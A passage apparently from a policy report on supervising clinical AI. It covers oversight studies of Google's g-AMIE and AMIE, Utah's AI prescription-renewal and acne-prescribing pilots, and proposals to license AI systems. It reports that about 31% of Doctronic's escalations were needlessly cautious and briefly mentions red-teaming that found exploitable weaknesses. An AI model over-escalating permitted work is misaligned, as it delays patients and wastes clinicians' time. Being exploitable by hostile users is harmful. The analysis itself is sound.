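g-AMIE followed the rule against giving advice about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The raters found that it had definitely given advice in none of its consultations, compared with 15% of the physicians' consultations and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Only one rater judged each consultation, and some cases were borderline. In one of these, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

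In one of the clear violations, a physician told a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medicine that they would order a blood test, because the dose needed adjusting. That might have been good care in an ordinary clinic. Compliance with the rule shows that an interviewer can leave the decision to someone else, but it doesn't measure how good the interviewer's own decisions would have been.

The clinicians had no training in text consultations or in working under the rule against advising patients. Medical students often learn to link each question to a possible diagnosis, and practising physicians are used to sharing their thinking as they go. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* warns that the workflow suits AI systems and that clinicians haven't trained for it.

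The results suggest that the clinicians' unfamiliarity with this kind of interview matters. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on most measures, though probably not because they are better diagnosticians. They had more years in practice, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that nursing education, which emphasizes asking broadly about a patient's history and experience, may have prepared some of them better for an interview in which they could not give medical advice. If unfamiliarity can affect which human group does better, it can also explain some of g-AMIE's lead over both. A fairer test would train the clinicians first and perhaps give them software to help write their notes.

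Overseers spent about 40% less time on a g-AMIE case than physicians had spent on a complete text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study. In the g-AMIE study itself, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. The study did not compare review time with the length of an ordinary spoken appointment or measure how much time the extra follow-up consultations would take, and a clinic would want to know both.

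### When the overseer edited

The physician's review is meant to make g-AMIE's conclusions safe to send, but in this study it rarely improved the diagnosis. The overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in the other 43. Edits improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 20% of the physicians' cases and about 17% of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

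Vedadi and colleagues don't give matching counts for the management plan, but they report that editing generally made g-AMIE's recommended investigations worse and its follow-up advice better.

Part of this may be regression towards the mean. g-AMIE's drafts started out stronger, so they had more room to get worse. The overseers also had a harder job than the raters, because the raters knew each patient's diagnosis. Many edits only shortened the note, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. An overseer might do this to save the next reader time, but a rater might then score the note as less complete.

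Even so, the raters judged the overseer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% of cases they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7% they thought g-AMIE had not gathered enough information to support a decision. They were even less satisfied with the decisions that followed the clinicians' interviews.

Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers consistently corrected one kind of error. g-AMIE sometimes misstated what a patient had told it, about as often as the clinicians did. These errors are the easiest to find in the cockpit because the transcript is next to the note, whereas judging whether a diagnosis is right takes knowledge that isn't on the screen.

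The overseers had no special training either, and they found editing mentally demanding. They were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. They might do better with practice and a clearer purpose for the note. For now, the strongest argument for this arrangement is that a named physician takes responsibility for the advice, but there is only weak evidence that the physician improves it. A later section looks at how well reviewers catch AI errors in general.

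### Questions nobody asked

One published transcript shows how much the overseer depends on the interview. A 47-year-old woman, played by an actor, reported burning stomach pain and said she had vomited twice in the past week. g-AMIE asked about her meals, weight, medicines and family history, but not what the vomit looked like. When it summarised the conversation and asked whether it had missed anything, she said the vomit had contained something like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

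g-AMIE added this to the note and recommended an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera. The invitation to add anything had worked. But a real patient who thought it was just something she had eaten might have kept quiet, and the physician would have received a tidy note about stomach pain with no mention of bleeding. She could have noticed the gap in the transcript, but only by thinking of the missing question herself.

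Each scenario came with ten warning signs to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten. Raters judged that g-AMIE lacked enough information in only 6.7% of cases, which supports this point.

The delay before a physician reviews the case is harder to excuse. At the end of the conversation, the woman with possible internal bleeding learned that she would get further instructions by email. That may be fine if a physician reads the note within minutes, but if nobody reads it until the next morning, the patient will have spent the night at home. All three groups of interviewers also missed several cases in which the scenario called for more urgent care. The cockpit gave the overseers two options, and they wanted others, including calling the patient directly and sending for an ambulance.

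A text chat also omits signs that physicians use, including a patient's gait, breathing and visible discomfort (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*). A patient can type "a bit short of breath" while struggling to finish a spoken sentence, and neither g-AMIE nor the overseer would know.

Google has since built a version of AMIE that works over video. One component talks to the patient, a second plans the consultation, and a third watches and listens for signs of illness. In a study of 100 scenarios with actors, independent physicians rated it about as highly as ten primary care physicians consulting over the same video link, and higher at finding physical signs and guiding examinations. Actors can imitate only some signs, though, and in separate automated tests the system occasionally misperceived what it saw or heard. Video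 alone would also not solve the overseer's problem, because if she receives only a written note, she still depends on what the system detected and included.

### One hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was the first prospective test of AMIE in a clinic. It followed 100 patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient already had an urgent care appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The patient's clinician was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

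AMIE had more freedom than g-AMIE, because it could end the conversation by giving patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. In return, the supervision was much closer. A trained internal medicine physician watched every chat live over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the physician's own camera and microphone off. This supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

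- someone appeared to be in immediate danger of harm
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient serious distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Right after the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. On the scale hospitals use for trainees, this level of supervision is close to having the supervisor in the room. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

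The supervisors made no safety stops in the 100 conversations, but they spoke up about three patients. One supervisor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. Under g-AMIE's arrangement, no supervisor would have been present during the chat to make the first two remarks. Both concerned the kind of warning sign that an overseer can easily learn about too late.

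Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but each version saw only about 50 patients, so the result for either version alone is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

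The clinic's staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. No patient turned out to need emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send such a patient to hospital. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

Even after this screening, two more patients had to leave the study during the chat, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health concern. Each had booked the appointment for a reason other than the one they wanted to discuss. A clinic that relies on the booking form to decide who may talk to the AI will sometimes let in patients outside the system's scope.

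For 98 patients who went on to their appointments, Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks later. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%), and ranked it first in 55 (56%). Physicians who didn't know which diagnoses and treatment plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

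In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. Research staff had to email the documents, which took time, so a better connection to the clinic's records might fix much of this. Until then, the treating clinician can't be relied on to spot AMIE's mistakes in about a quarter of visits.

The Boston study took a lot of physicians' time because one doctor watched the chat and a different clinician saw the patient. That made sense for a first test, but it would defeat the purpose of saving work. The study also doesn't show that g-AMIE's asynchronous version is safe, because that version removes the live supervisor. And g-AMIE's results with actors don't show that a patient can safely hear possible diagnoses with no physician listening.

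In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in February that Google and the American healthcare provider Included Health would run a larger trial, comparing conversational AI with standard practice among patients across the United States. They didn't describe how clinicians would supervise the conversations. Google has since launched the study, which Palepu and Schaekermann described as ongoing in August, without reporting results. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) have also set out Google DeepMind's research towards an "AI co-clinician", which would help doctors and patients under a physician's authority.

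## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

AMIE and g-AMIE could suggest a treatment, but neither could send a prescription to a pharmacy. Utah has given several companies legal permission to let software do that. Doctronic, a telehealth company, began using AI to renew prescriptions in January 2026, and in October Nolla Health began using it to start acne treatment. Both pilots start with prior approval and are supposed to move on to retrospective review and then to spot checks, in stages that Utah calls phases.

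### What the state waives

Utah law prohibits prescribing without a licence, and a company whose software did so would also break the law. In 2024 the legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign regulatory mitigation agreements. The *Utah Code* defines these as agreements that let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign, which for prescribing means the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

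Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the heading, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The state makes three concessions, and they apply only to renewals under the agreement:

- It will not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice.
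- It relaxes some telehealth rules. For example, the software doesn't have to keep a medical record that the patient can see.
- It will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), patients can still sue, and privacy and federal laws still apply, although the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

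The concession on discipline matters because every prescription goes out under a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the licensing standards for these clinicians as "untouched" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but that is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of them. A licensing agency can discipline a careless doctor before anyone is hurt, while a malpractice claim requires an injured patient. The doctor whose name is on a renewal therefore has less reason to look at it in the later phases.

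The permission lasts 12 months, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now says it may grant two. The legislature has since amended the law behind these agreements in *H.B. 320*, which may explain the difference.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The man with the lisinopril renewal could use Doctronic, because its original list of 192 drugs includes lisinopril and spironolactone. He would create a free account, prove his identity through an outside service and photograph his pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug, dose and name from the photo and checks that the name matches his. It then looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

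The software then asks him what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests he was due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and, once prior approval has ended, sends it straight to the pharmacy he chose. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot, reports a charge of $4.

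The software must escalate a case to a doctor when the patient's condition is complicated, the information conflicts or a symptom may come from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor. But if the software can't verify a patient's name or label, it gives him an email address for technical support instead of sending him to a doctor. This is little help to a patient who is about to run out of medication.

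The software may not start a drug or change a dose. It also may not renew injections, short courses of antibiotics or controlled substances, which are under special legal restrictions because people may misuse them. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

Doctronic would catch the man's spironolactone only if he mentioned it or the pharmacy record showed it. Even then, without his medical record, the software could only ask him whether he had had a potassium test and what the result was.

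### How many renewals doctors check

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, sets out the three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review every one afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

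Published accounts of these numbers conflict. Dinsmore describes 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. The contract has changed, and the office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, with each group moving to the next phase separately. Dinsmore's account leaves out the phase before sampling, in which doctors review all the renewals of 1,000 patients. It is unclear how the office will count those 1,000 patients when some groups of medicines reach that phase months before others.

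Counting by group is an improvement because only five of the 192 drugs were in the class that prevents blood clots, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. If patients had requested every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included six or seven from that class. The software could then have begun sending out renewals of rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, on evidence that came mostly from blood-pressure tablets and allergy medicines. If the new groups match the nine classes on the list, doctors will have approved 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time every class has reached the next stage.

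The agreement is much less exact about how well the software must perform. It requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the software but sets no minimum rate. The office must approve the move to the next phase and can use its own judgment.

One listed benchmark is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. This doesn't measure safety, since software that renewed everything would score 100%. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but a benchmark that rises with every approval encourages less escalation, even without a target.

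Doctronic also started with little direct evidence about renewals. Its proposal relies on a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care involves diagnosing a new illness, whereas the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription and the patient doesn't mention it.

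### 91% agreement, or 97%

Data published in May 2026 cover the pilot's first months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. They thought escalation was justified in 69% of the escalated cases and overly cautious in 31%. Origo describes the number of cases only as limited, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 91%.

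At these percentages, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would reject about 65 of those. In the first phase, a doctor stops those 65 before the patient gets the drug. Under retrospective review, they would go to the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them, and in the final phase doctors would review only three to seven of the 65.

Not all 65 would be dangerous. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published risk scale and placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is somewhat reassuring, but during that period doctors were stopping the renewals they disagreed with.

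The excessive escalations cause a different problem, because they delay patients and take up doctors' time. Of the 280 escalations in every 1,000 requests, doctors would consider about 87 needlessly cautious. The company could make the software less cautious, but the software would then probably also renew prescriptions for some of the 193 patients it was right to escalate. A hospital faces the same trade-off when it lowers the threshold for classifying a chest X-ray as normal.

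Agreement rises to 97% if a recommendation counts as correct when either of two doctors approved it. Under this rule, the second doctor can turn the first doctor's rejection into an agreement but can't overturn an approval, so the result can't be lower than the more lenient doctor's own rate.

The opposite rule, which counts agreement only when both doctors approve, would make the software look worse. Suppose both doctors reviewed every recommendation, each approved 91%, and 97% were approved by at least one of them. The share approved by both would be 91 + 91 − 97 = 85%. The same reviews would then give an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on the counting rule.

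A reasonable argument for the lenient rule is that doctors differ about borderline renewals, so it seems unfair to mark the software wrong when one of two competent doctors agrees with it. The 3% that neither doctor would approve are more worrying. If two doctors each rejected 9% of renewals at random, both would reject the same one less than 1% of the time. The actual overlap was larger, which suggests that many of these recommendations had real faults. In 1,000 requests there would be about 22 of them.

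The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The company needs high agreement to reach the next phase, and the doctors were checking recommendations the software had already made. Neither fact shows that they approved anything they shouldn't have. But Utah could get much better evidence, at modest cost, by having outside doctors decide a few hundred of the same requests without seeing the software's answers.

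### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the state on licensing doctors. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members wrote to ask for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They feared the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and warned against letting financial motives override the duty to protect patients. They also thought the state should have consulted them first, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the board considers itself best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care.

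The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division answered that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the office could change or cancel it at any time. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and added in a footnote that members should send such letters only after a public meeting.

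The reply addressed the danger in April well, since a doctor then had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It addressed the board's main worry less well, because the agreement allows the software to act alone later. Having a doctor approve every renewal makes phase one safe, but it can't show that the software would be safe without that approval. Suspending the pilot, however, would have stopped the state from collecting the data that could settle that question, and patients in the pilot were getting at least as much medical review as many people get for a repeat prescription. The refusal to suspend it was defensible, provided that the state won't let the software act alone if it performs poorly in phase one.

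Three days before the board's letter, Bressman (2026) also criticized the state's approach, calling it a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

Outside testers had also red-teamed the software, meaning they tried to make it misbehave, and found potential weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevent the release of controlled substances. In phase one, a doctor still reviews renewals before they are issued, so these weaknesses would matter more once that review happens afterwards.

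The board gained influence from the dispute. It now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office, and the office shows it new proposals before approving them.

### Renewing drugs without the medical record

Critics had also complained that Doctronic renews prescriptions without seeing the patient's full medical record. The office accepted in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May that a pharmacy record shows only which drugs the patient collected. A medical record may also hold blood tests, blood-pressure readings, allergies, a new diagnosis or a hospital letter stopping a drug.

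The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or to give the patient a free video appointment, before any AI renewal. It rejected this because many people, by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah, have no regular doctor whose records the company could fetch, and they are among the people the pilot is meant to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage every patient to share the record or take the free appointment, and write down the reason if the patient declines both.

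The office's strongest argument was that ordinary care is often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills after barely looking at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill for up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If a quick renewal keeps people on their medicines, refusing it also does harm.

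The office recognized that the comparison has limits, since a pharmacist speaks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing test results also matter most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic handles.

The office also argues, less convincingly, that Doctronic's list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid blood tests, and metformin, for which the office itself says kidney results are relevant. It also includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which require potassium tests. A medical record would add a lot of useful information for these drugs, so the case for making it optional has to rest on access to care and on a doctor's review of each renewal, which ends in the later phases.

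The office's own proposals for riskier drugs suggest that it saw the problem:

- **Flecainide**, which controls abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding before each refill. Any worrying answer should go to a doctor. The first renewal should last only 30 days, and the patient should see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that.
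- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, should require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.
- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should have no automatic renewal for short courses, and long-term prednisone users should see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter.

The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, which left 190 drugs on the list.

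The memorandum also addressed Doctronic's terms of service, which denied that the company could be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had a stroke because of a $4 renewal could have been limited to $200 in damages. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, and it now says participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

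### The end of Doctronic's first year

The 12 months began with the last signature on 24 October 2025, although the pilot did not start until January 2026. Origo reported that, as of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The company had therefore spent all or nearly all of its first year in phase one. It had permission for software to renew prescriptions alone, but only in a later phase that it had not yet reached.

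The agreement gave Doctronic until 30 days before the end of the term to request an extension, and required the office to decide before the term expired. The office says an extension is not automatic. If it grants none, the waiver ends and the usual rules apply again. Doctronic could presumably still offer its software as an assistant to doctors who make the decision themselves, but the software could not move on to sending renewals before a doctor reviews them.

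A slow first phase is a reasonable result for a pilot of this kind. The state learned that its original count of 250 was too crude and that two drugs shouldn't have been on the list, and it changed both the count and the list before the software had acted alone. It doesn't yet know whether patients benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had left most measurements of benefit for the later phases, so its update had only anecdotes about convenience and round-the-clock service.

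### Three narrower pilots

Utah has since applied the same approach to other companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its agreement with Legion Health as a specialised version of Doctronic's, covering psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as antidepressants. The agreement excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Patients who are pregnant or have suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a severe side effect are referred to a clinician at once.

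Unlike Doctronic, Legion has to reach fixed agreement rates. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its decisions in the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000, which they review afterwards, they must agree with more than 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would miss both thresholds, as would the more generous 97%.

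On 5 October 2026, the office announced agreements with August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla Health. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out their terms. August AI renews long-term medicines for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and also screens for suicidal thoughts and gaps in treatment. Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to assign a diagnosis to women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and drafts home exercise plans, which physical therapists check at first. August AI and Expect Fitness both need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

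The state also signed agreements that let two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, test AI tools and report back. Intermountain's chief strategy officer said that up to 40% of today's providers could retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A shortage on that scale is a good reason to test AI prescribing, but it could also leave too few clinicians to review the AI's decisions.

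### Nolla and the first new prescriptions

Nolla's software makes the first treatment decision, whereas Doctronic's checks whether a doctor's earlier decision still holds. A patient scans their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses a treatment and, once prior approval has ended, sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Nolla's software therefore has more authority over each patient than Doctronic's does, but its scope is much smaller, covering only adults with mild to moderate acne and eight topical drugs.

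Fixed rules, or hard stops, block the software from treating patients who have severe acne, are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have a known reason to avoid the drug. The software also can't prescribe pills. Nolla's chief executive argues that the only likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

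Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the prescriptions go out. For the next 400 patients, the software sends the prescriptions and doctors review them weekly. After that, doctors check at least 10% every month. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts the second group at about 500, which may include the first 100.

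Reports also differ on how many doctors review each early prescription. HealthDay mentions one, but the state requires two independent doctors licensed in Utah, and Holland & Knight also give two in their summary of Nolla's agreement. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Nolla was the first of these companies to meet the board before its pilot was approved, apparently because of the dispute over Doctronic.

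| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software decides | Whether to renew one of about 190 drugs | Whether to renew a psychiatric drug | Whether to start or renew one of eight acne drugs |
| Prior approval | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 400 patients |
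| Spot checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

To leave the first phase, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops and the office's approval. With 100 patients, it could meet the agreement threshold despite five disputed prescriptions, and the result would prove little about rare errors. In its general description of such pilots, the office refers to "hundreds of cases" at this point, so Nolla's first phase looks short by the state's own account.

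Because two doctors review each prescription, the result could also depend on how agreement is counted. If each doctor independently approved 96% of prescriptions, at least one would approve 99.8% of them, but both would approve only about 92%. Nolla would pass if one approval counted as agreement but fail if both were required. Since both doctors must approve a prescription before it goes out, it would make sense to require both approvals when counting agreement.

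A lower pass mark is easier to defend for an acne cream than for an antidepressant. Most wrong choices of cream would irritate the skin or leave the acne unchanged, and stopping the cream would usually undo any harm. A wrong diagnosis would be more serious, because the software might keep treating a condition that isn't acne. Weekly check-ins should catch some of these mistakes, since patients who don't improve are referred to a clinician.

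Nolla also has a clearer rule than Doctronic's original agreement for when the software loses authority. The company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. The software can then no longer act alone, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic's original agreement lets the office intervene but names no event that automatically makes doctors approve prescriptions in advance again.

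The physician members of the board may still have reason to worry about scope creep, the gradual spread of a system into decisions it was never tested on. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and that Nolla is exploring birth control. Hormonal contraceptives can cause blood clots in some women, so good results with acne creams would be almost no evidence that the software could prescribe them safely. Doctronic's proposal described refills as a starting point and suggested that its AI could eventually manage chronic conditions.

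Under Doctronic's agreement, the office's director can change the company's permissions by approving an amendment in writing after consulting the licensing division. The agreement doesn't require a public hearing or the board's consent. The changes the office has announced so far have made the pilot stricter by removing two drugs and requiring more prior approvals, but the same procedure could add drugs or patients just as quickly.

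## Proposals to license AI systems as clinicians are licensed

Utah negotiates a separate contract with each company, and each contract expires after a year or two. Licensing would replace these contracts with standing rules for every company. Each AI system would have to pass an entry test, work under supervision for a period, stay within a defined scope and have its licence renewed regularly. A public body could revoke the licence. Two groups of American academics have proposed licensing under federal law, and a think tank has written a bill for the states.

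### The "AI residency"

Eric Bressman, the physician who called Utah's approach a flawed playbook, had helped to write an alternative before the pilot began. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), which he wrote with Shachar, Stern and Ateev Mehrotra for JAMA Internal Medicine, notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. The clearance process works best for a product with one manufacturer and one use. A product based on a language model may have dozens of uses and several makers, because one company trains the model, another fine-tunes it and others add plug-ins.

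Bressman and his co-authors compare a doctor's licence with an AI licence, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces their comparison. An AI product would first pass technical tests of specific competencies, the equivalent of a doctor's board examinations. It would then serve what they call a residency, working under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", which would be health systems with AI expertise.

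The licence would list the functions the product may perform, the patients it may serve and how closely a clinician must supervise each function. A hospital could narrow that list, much as it decides which operations a licensed surgeon may perform there. Every year the product would retake updated tests, and a licensing board would review its clinical results. The board could put the product on probation, demand a software patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would name the disciplined models.

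Annual testing suits doctors better than software. If a developer changes the model every two months, five new versions could be used to treat patients between one test and the next.

The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for errors while the product's licence is restricted or its function is high-risk. Liability would shift to the developer as the product gained autonomy, which the proposal associates with lower-risk functions. For example, if prescription-renewal software overlooked a patient's spironolactone, the doctor who approved the lisinopril and her clinic would be liable in the early stages, but the software company would be liable once the software renewed prescriptions alone.

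### A median exam score and a federal office

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained the framework to Penn LDI using the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians.

The AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exam. This is stricter than the human standard, since many candidates who score below the median still pass. It may be awkward to apply, because the examiners have reported Step 1 only as pass or fail since 2022.

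Next, the system would work in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, until it had performed adequately with a set number of patients. The licence would then cover a defined scope in that setting. In Bergman's example, the system might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developer fees. Its certificate of competence would bind the states, but they would keep control over enforcement, supervision and scope of practice. Bergman puts "real responsibility" on the institution that uses the system, including a duty to test it on its own patients. Bressman and his co-authors are more specific about when liability should pass to the developer.

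### A state licence for the company

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that legislators in any state can introduce. The institute is a think tank funded by the technology entrepreneur Joe Lonsdale, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. The bill would license the company that runs the AI service, and each licence would have a class and an autonomy level.

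| Class or level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Class A | Services that the state regulates as medical practice and that don't rely on FDA clearance |
| Class B | Services that the FDA has cleared or approved as devices |
| Class C | Therapy, coaching or monitoring, without making a diagnosis |
| L0 | Services that need no licence but want one, for example to bill insurers |
| L1 | Advice on critical or time-sensitive conditions |
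| L2 | The system acts under a clinician who can intervene |
| L3 | The system acts without a clinician's involvement in each case |

Level L2 is broad enough to cover both prior approval and retrospective review, since a clinician can intervene in either. An AI system might therefore move from one to the other without a change of licence, although Utah treats that move as a new phase.

Under the bill, an applicant needs malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, a medical director, background checks and a plan for closing down. The bill does not prescribe a particular exam, but the state's licensing director must publish benchmarks at least as demanding as the performance of a reasonably prudent clinician.

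A company's first licence is provisional for two years, or less if the company shows sooner that it meets the benchmarks. During that time, the director may limit the number of patients or require doctors to review a defined number of cases. The bill allows a provisional licence at L3 and doesn't require either restriction, whereas both academic designs require a supervised period.

Some of the limits would also be easy to get around. Despite a cap on numbers or a restriction to certain counties, a company could treat any consenting patient in the state if a physician attested to a "high need". High needs include having a terminal illness, living in an area short of clinicians, and having several chronic conditions, so a patient with high blood pressure and diabetes would qualify. The attestation wouldn't remove a requirement for physician review, so a state that wanted a slow start would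 have to rely more on that requirement than on a cap.

Systems at L2 and L3 could prescribe anything within their approved scope except controlled substances. To move from L2 to L3, a company would submit safety data showing that its system performs at least as well as humans. It would report on performance every year, and the director could suspend the licence if results got worse. It would also keep a copy of every version of its software for two years, so that an auditor could replay a disputed decision. The copy need not include parts the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, even though that model would have produced the decision in many products.

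The director could fine the company or restrict, suspend or revoke its licence, and the state's other licensing boards could not interfere. Patients could sue the company as they would a clinician. But while the licence was provisional, each state would set a cap on damages for pain and suffering, except in cases such as gross negligence.

The bill also gives the director 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and usually 90 more to grant or refuse the licence. If the director misses the second deadline, the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. A short-staffed agency could therefore license a system before finishing its review.

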